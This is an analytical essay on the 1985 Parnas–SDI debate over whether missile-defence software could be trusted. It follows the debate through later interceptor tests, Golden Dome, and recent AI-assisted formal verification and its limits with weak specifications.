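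Parnas replied that the platforms would still form a system, whatever Lipton called it. He thought the task was so hard that the defence would need all the information it could get, so the platforms would have to interact. He also said that the argument for several layers was valid only if the layers were statistically independent, which nobody had shown and which he thought was probably false. To illustrate how clever people defeat a system, he described a fraudulent $38,000 cheque that carried one bank's name and another's magnetic code. It went back and forth between the two banks until the money was long gone. Lipton answered that the banking system had not collapsed.

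Parnas had already told the Senate that his criticisms covered decentralised designs as well as centralised ones, though some apply less to decentralised designs. Independent platforms would remove many of the interactions that he said nobody could follow, and an error in one platform's records would not spread to the others. But the Soviet Union would still choose the decoys, and an attack would still be the first realistic test of the platforms' response.

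### The telephone network and the space shuttle

Defenders of SDI also pointed to large systems that people already trusted. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, which Gordon covered, Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, cited the American telephone system as an example. He said some critics were demanding perfect software, when a large system could compensate for errors. "The network as a whole is more reliable than its individual components," he told the senators. Parnas replied that people had used the telephone network extensively, and that it did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail. Cohen testified that programmers could build the software SDI needed, though he expected no software breakthroughs. He suggested that critics had turned to software because progress in areas such as sensors had weakened their other technical objections.

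In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) compared AT&T's telephone switching program, which had 50 million lines of code, with the 6 to 10 million instructions that the Fletcher Report called for. The telephone program had 14,000 interconnections between its parts, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He said it had worked well from the moment AT&T switched it on, although nobody had tested it "in battle".

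This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ten million lines are too many to manage. But Parnas did not rest his case on size, and the telephone network's record looked less impressive from the inside. Barry Shein of Boston University told readers of the Arms-Discussion Digest about a friend, a software engineer at Bell in the 1970s, who had many stories of its failures. A caller cut off in Manhattan had no way of knowing that 25,000 other calls had been lost too, and simply redialled while engineers switched in a backup. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto replied to another sceptic that the worldwide telephone system was far more complex than anything else people had built, but added that the experience would not necessarily carry over to SDI. Shein's story suggests one reason, since a defence that misses a warhead cannot try again later as a caller can.

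At MIT, Cohen used the space shuttle as his example of large, complex software that worked. The panel made the same comparison more carefully in its report. It acknowledged that the shuttle's software had errors, which became famous whenever they delayed a launch, but wrote that the shuttle had never encountered one in the code that controlled its ascent and descent. The panel concluded that engineers should identify the critical parts of a program, keep them simple and put the most effort into them. For example, it suggested program verification for the code that released weapons.

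Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president cannot telephone Moscow and ask for a nuclear war to start later. Neumann reported that a backup computer on the shuttle Discovery had malfunctioned 25 minutes before lift-off that August, after working perfectly in earlier tests, and that NASA put off the launch. Officials were almost sure that the cause was a hardware fault, and the delay gave them time to find out.

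Bowyer later drew up a table for his students comparing SDI with other complex systems. These are some of its entries, with two closely related columns on sensors combined.

| System | Must respond in real time | Must interpret sensor data in uncontrolled conditions | Faces an intelligent adversary trying to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | No | Yes |
| Telephone switching | Yes | No | No |
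| Space shuttle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fighter jet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SDI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bowyer also considered whether an adversary controls the starting conditions and whether the system needs coordinated computing on many machines. Only SDI received an unqualified yes on either point. The fighter jet comes closest to SDI overall, but air forces fly their aircraft many times and can correct the software after early failures. Seitz's architecture was meant to reduce only the need for coordination, so an adversary would still control the starting conditions.

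### McCarthy's separate argument

McCarthy objected to computer scientists using the authority of their subject against a programme that he thought they opposed for other reasons. He did not defend the panel's architecture or any other. The journal *Science* had quoted Anthony Ralston as seeing no prospect of ten million correct lines of code in any foreseeable future. A week after his letter, McCarthy (1985) replied in *Statement on SDI* that no principle of computer science set a limit at ten million lines or any other number. He added that large projects had succeeded or failed depending on ordinary things such as clear plans, competent management and enough money.

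McCarthy (1985) recalled in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* that he had also put the argument to three influential congressmen, writing to them at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, one of SDI's main scientific defenders.

Parnas answered on 15 August that he held only that nobody could know the program was debugged, which he called "a much weaker and safer position". He claimed "fundamental computer science reasons" for this, citing the size of even the most compact mathematical description of a large program and people's inability to know that the specification is right. Peter Karp, writing on a Stanford bulletin board, accepted that theory could not prove reliable SDI software impossible. He said responsible professionals should instead ask how likely such software was, judging by their experience of large systems.

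McCarthy admitted that he did not know the software engineering literature, where much of that experience was recorded. He was more hopeful about error-free code than SDIO's own advisers, who agreed with Ralston that nobody should expect ten million lines of it. But the Eastport Study Group supported him on the narrower point about principle, writing that no laws or formulae could accurately predict whether a large software project would succeed. It therefore warned SDIO that the eventual choice of architecture would have to rest partly on qualitative judgement.

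## Where the two sides part, and what later evidence shows

Parnas and the panel agreed that the software would contain errors and that nobody could rehearse a nuclear war. They disagreed about how well the defence had to work, partly because they relied on different passages of the same Reagan speech. According to Bowyer, Parnas held SDI to Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", while Seitz preferred the passage in which Reagan ordered a long-term research programme to begin eliminating the threat. Seitz's standard was much easier to meet, because a programme could begin eliminating the threat without finishing.

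### How much trust is enough

Parnas suggested at MIT that people should be as confident in the shield as they are that their car will start. The Eastport Study Group expected much less of the first defences, to be built in the 1990s. It wrote that they would not be "near-perfect" but would stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less certain of an attack's result. It thought that in the decade after 2000 a defence could be good enough that the United States would no longer depend solely on the threat of retaliation. Americans themselves would have to trust the software before they could rely on it in that way.

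Bowyer judged in 2002 that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. He summed up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." Bowyer admitted that this summary was too simple, and it leaves out the panel's written argument for judging the whole defence from tests of its parts. He also pointed out that a government might want a defence it could not trust. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had argued in 2001 that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate. Someone who holds that view can accept Parnas's argument about software and still want to build the system.

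Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the software question. Parnas and Seitz both sat on the advisory panel for the agency's report, *SDI* (1988), as did Garwin and Shore, but the agency alone was responsible for the conclusions. It found "a significant probability", meaning "one large enough to take seriously", that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the United States used it in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance, a threshold it called arbitrary, and gave no figure for the probability. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that such a failure was likely, a stronger claim than the agency made.

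SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They noted that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without testing either as a complete system. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the software would pass even the more realistic peacetime tests, and saw little sign that programming methods were improving fast enough to help.

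But the agency thought the risk might be acceptable in a first, limited deployment. That system would have destroyed between a few warheads and a modest fraction of them, so its failure would not have changed the strategic balance much. The Soviet Union could not have been sure that the system would fail unless it had a secret countermeasure, such as a bug planted by a saboteur. The agency cautioned, however, that the United States would not want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system in which it had little confidence. Parnas's argument is strongest against the promise of a leakproof shield, but SDIO told the agency that neither it nor Reagan had ever sought one.

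SDIO used a simple example to show that a limited defence can still be useful. Suppose 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 missile silos, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 silos and three at each of the others. The defender has 1,000 perfect interceptors. If they pick warheads at random, about 312 silos survive. If the defender first protects the 500 silos facing one warhead, then assigns the remaining interceptors three to a silo among the others, 666 survive. SDIO called this "adaptive preferential defense". It works for silos, because the country can accept losing some of them, but it would do little for cities.

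It also requires more of the software, which would have to predict where each warhead was going, compare the threats to every silo and avoid wasting interceptors on decoys. So a more modest goal for the defence did not always mean a simpler program. The orbiting layer of the first deployment did become simpler, because its satellites would have been so far apart that each could usually fire at targets in its own range without consulting its neighbours, much as the panel had recommended. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* presents supporters' general case for decentralisation, comparing a centralised network to Christmas lights wired in series.

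By 2002 American planners worried mainly about a handful of warheads from a hostile smaller state, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. Bowyer expected students to accept Parnas's argument but still feel that a defence against so few warheads might be possible. He suggested that the reason was spare capacity, since engineers could build a system much larger than the threat required, which could tolerate some failures.

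Suppose five warheads arrive and each interceptor independently has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. Four shots at each warhead will stop all five about 72 per cent of the time, and more shots will raise that figure. In a small enough attack, the defender can also fire at everything, so the software doesn't need to recognise decoys. This is a real answer to Parnas, but decoys quickly make it expensive. If ten decoys accompany each warhead, firing four shots at every object takes 220 interceptors.

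### Writing a specification for an enemy's attack

The dispute over TRW, a defence contractor, was about software for telling warheads from decoys. Nira Schwartz, a whistle-blower, alleged that TRW knew the software performed far worse than it had told the government. Bowyer quotes a Pentagon criminal investigator who said there was scientific proof that the technology "does not, cannot, and will not work". A team that reviewed the allegations called the programs "well designed" and said they worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about the enemy's warheads and decoys.

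These opinions conflict and do not establish whether TRW committed fraud. Even the favourable one depended on knowing what the enemy would launch, which Bowyer recognised as the weakness Parnas had identified in 1985. Congressman Curt Weldon, a supporter of missile defence, compared its critics to people who had doubted the Moon landing. Bowyer replied that the Moon programme had to solve problems set by nature, whereas missile defence faces an enemy who wants it to fail. In practice, he wrote, designers assume a specification and hope it covers the real attack.

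Early interceptor tests did little to check such assumptions. Bowyer quotes an IEEE Spectrum survey of 20 attempts, over about 15 years, to destroy a target by colliding with it, of which six succeeded. No target manoeuvred to evade the interceptor or was hidden among decoys, and no test used a real battle management system to combine data from several kinds of sensor.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that now defends the United States against long-range missiles, grew out of a Clinton administration programme that began flight-testing interceptors in 1997, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups* gives part of the system's record up to about 2018. Of the 44 interceptors then deployed, 20 carried a kill vehicle (the part that hits the target) that had succeeded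 in two of four tests, the last of them in 2008. More than a third carried a newer version, which had also succeeded half the time. Two hits in four tests are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 93 per cent. The federation also quotes a description of the tests as having "less than 50 percent operational realism".

Later tests were more demanding. In March 2019 two interceptors launched together hit a target standing in for an intercontinental missile, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*. Another test, described in Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly*, showed that an upgraded interceptor could engage a missile sooner. Engineers can clearly build weapons that hit a missile in space, but it is still uncertain how well the system would cope with decoys that its designers did not expect.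 In a 2017 memo reported by ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon said the system could stop several missiles that used "basic countermeasures", a claim that does not cover advanced ones.

The Pentagon now plans for changes in the specification. The Missile Defense Agency, a successor to SDIO, is developing a new interceptor whose key requirements depend on what other countries build. In early fiscal 2025, it gave the intelligence agencies a list of warning signs to watch for, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO had also recommended that the agency use simulations that fully represent difficult interceptions. Better intelligence gives programmers time to adapt to a decoy that an enemy has tested or deployed, but it doesn't help with one that first appears in the attack.

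Regional defences have been used repeatedly in war, which Parnas said could never happen with SDI. Lieutenant General Collins described Iran's recent attacks in a written statement to the House Armed Services Committee in 2026. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles. That October it fired more than 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, and it attacked again in June 2025 and March 2026. Collins wrote that Israeli, American and partner forces had defeated these attacks, and that the United States had networked its Aegis, THAAD and Patriot defences. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, also listed sustained operations during the June 2025 war among the capabilities demonstrated that year.

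This is better evidence than a planned test, because Iran chose the missiles and the timing. It also fits Parnas's account of how software becomes reliable, since crews and programmers could study one raid before the next, and a missile that got through did not destroy a city. Patriot's history shows why the chance to learn from failures matters. Kanakia, in *Who Speaks for Science?*, attributes two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war to bugs in the system.

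Golden Dome, the Pentagon's planned shield for the whole United States, is much closer to SDI. Its first large tests focused on command-and-control software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests were meant to check the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over larger areas than the military had tried before. A consortium of nine companies is guiding the command network. Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year, but these depend on funding from Congress. The Pentagon projects a total cost of $180 billion, while some independent estimates exceed $1 trillion.

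Testing command software this early follows the Eastport panel's advice to develop battle management and the architecture together. SDIO had agreed with the panel in 1986 that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to delay everything else. Gibson also said the design relies on "disaggregation", which sounds like the panel's loosely coordinated battle groups. But the Pentagon has not published the architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how well each part would work after losing contact with the others, or which decisions, if any, the designers would leave to AI.

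### What proofs can now establish

When Parnas wrote about program verification, he had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The project, a collaboration with Theorem, also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. Verification had previously required too much expert labour for most software projects to consider it.

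EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about the small programs used in fuzz testing, which feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Claude proved that, for 239 of these small programs, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, assuming a particular model of the processor and operating system. Since 64 megabytes is more than 500 million bits, each proof covers more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs, far too many to test. Parnas's doubt about the length of programs is therefore much weaker.

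These proofs hold even if an attacker chooses the input, so an intelligent enemy doesn't always make a specification impossible. Programmers can define a crash without knowing anything about the attacker, but they can't define a correct decision to shoot this way, because it depends on what is inside an object hundreds of kilometres away. If a decoy and a warhead produce identical sensor readings, no program can classify both correctly, whatever programmers have proved about it.

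Physics can sometimes supply the missing information, as air resistance does in the terminal phase. For the midcourse phase, SDIO was studying a way to identify warheads by their weight. One satellite would fire hydrogen atoms at each object, and others would look for the radiation that heavy objects give off. If this had worked, programmers would have had a much better specification, but the improvement would have come from the sensors.

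A proof can fail to guarantee the right answer even when one exists. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass, although the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

They then used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier method of producing verified code on a set of short exercises. The proof checker accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Only 1.9 per cent of those carried a guarantee tied to a separate specification, and almost 95 per cent carried no formal guarantee about their results. Vempaty and colleagues blamed the practice of reporting one "verified" score, since the original method did not require such guarantees. In their own system, every accepted program had a guarantee of the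 right form, yet between 11 and 15 per cent failed hidden tests. Researchers can check programs for exercises like these against known answers, but they have no such answers for a future enemy's decoys.

People who work with these tools have noticed the same limit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the work that remains. But Wayne (2026), who teaches a language for checking designs, also warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "we need to have a property to verify". The software that a verified program runs on can also contain errors. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified compression program and finding a memory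 error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which it ran.

Bowyer was writing about Parnas and SDI, while the more recent warnings about proofs and specifications concern current software tools. They support Parnas's reasoning but don't address the debate itself. For missile defence, the new proofs would be most useful against shared failures inside the code. If every satellite runs the same program for reading messages, one malformed message might crash them all. A proof could rule that out, but it could not rule out every satellite mistaking the same new decoy for a warhead.

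### Systems that learn from examples

Parnas's harshest criticism of AI concerned programs built from experts' rules of thumb. Jacky, who had watched the MIT debate, later criticised the Pentagon's wider plans for AI in a chapter of *Computers in Battle* (1987). Much of today's AI learns from examples rather than from such rules. To train a classifier, developers show it many labelled sensor readings, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

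Training a classifier on examples avoids some of the trouble Parnas described. Nobody has to turn an expert's intuition into rules, and the classifier may find patterns that no expert could put into words. Developers can also measure its accuracy on examples kept out of training. But the training examples now replace much of the specification. Nobody has recordings of a mass nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely on flight tests and simulations, with decoys designed by their own side.

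Suppose an attack contains 100 warheads and 10,000 decoys, and the classifier correctly classifies 99 per cent of each. It will identify 99 warheads and mistake 100 decoys for warheads, leaving the defender with 199 targets. If the enemy switches to a decoy that fools the classifier half the time, the defender will have about 5,100 targets, even though the classifier still scores 99 per cent on the old examples.

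With a written rule, an engineer can at least see which threshold the enemy has exploited. Engineers can seldom find such a clear explanation in the internal numbers of a learned classifier. But developers can retrain the classifier after a raid, so learning is more promising for regional defences that face repeated attacks than for a shield against a single nuclear attack.

### Why physicists carried more authority

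In *Speaking as scientists* (2004), the historian Rebecca Slayton compared how physicists and computer scientists responded to Reagan. Physicists described SDI in terms of fairly simple systems that obey physical laws, which helped them reach some consensus. For example, the wavelength of a laser and the width of its mirror limit how tightly the beam can focus, so physicists with opposite political views can agree on the smallest spot it could make on a distant missile. Computer scientists had to discuss complex systems and the ways people produce them, and remained divided between theory and practice.

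In their debate, McCarthy asked what theory ruled out, while Parnas relied heavily on experience. The Office of Technology Assessment drew on both "the nature of software" and experience with large systems, and presented its conclusion as a judgement.

Computing experts did have more influence than before. In a talk that Kanakia reported, Slayton compared SDI with the argument over anti-ballistic missiles in the late 1960s. Computer professionals had called that defence infeasible too, but its supporters could easily dismiss them as pessimists. By the 1980s the profession had higher scientific standing, and the Pentagon was putting more computer professionals on expert panels. Parnas's resignation from one of those panels made the front page of the New York Times.
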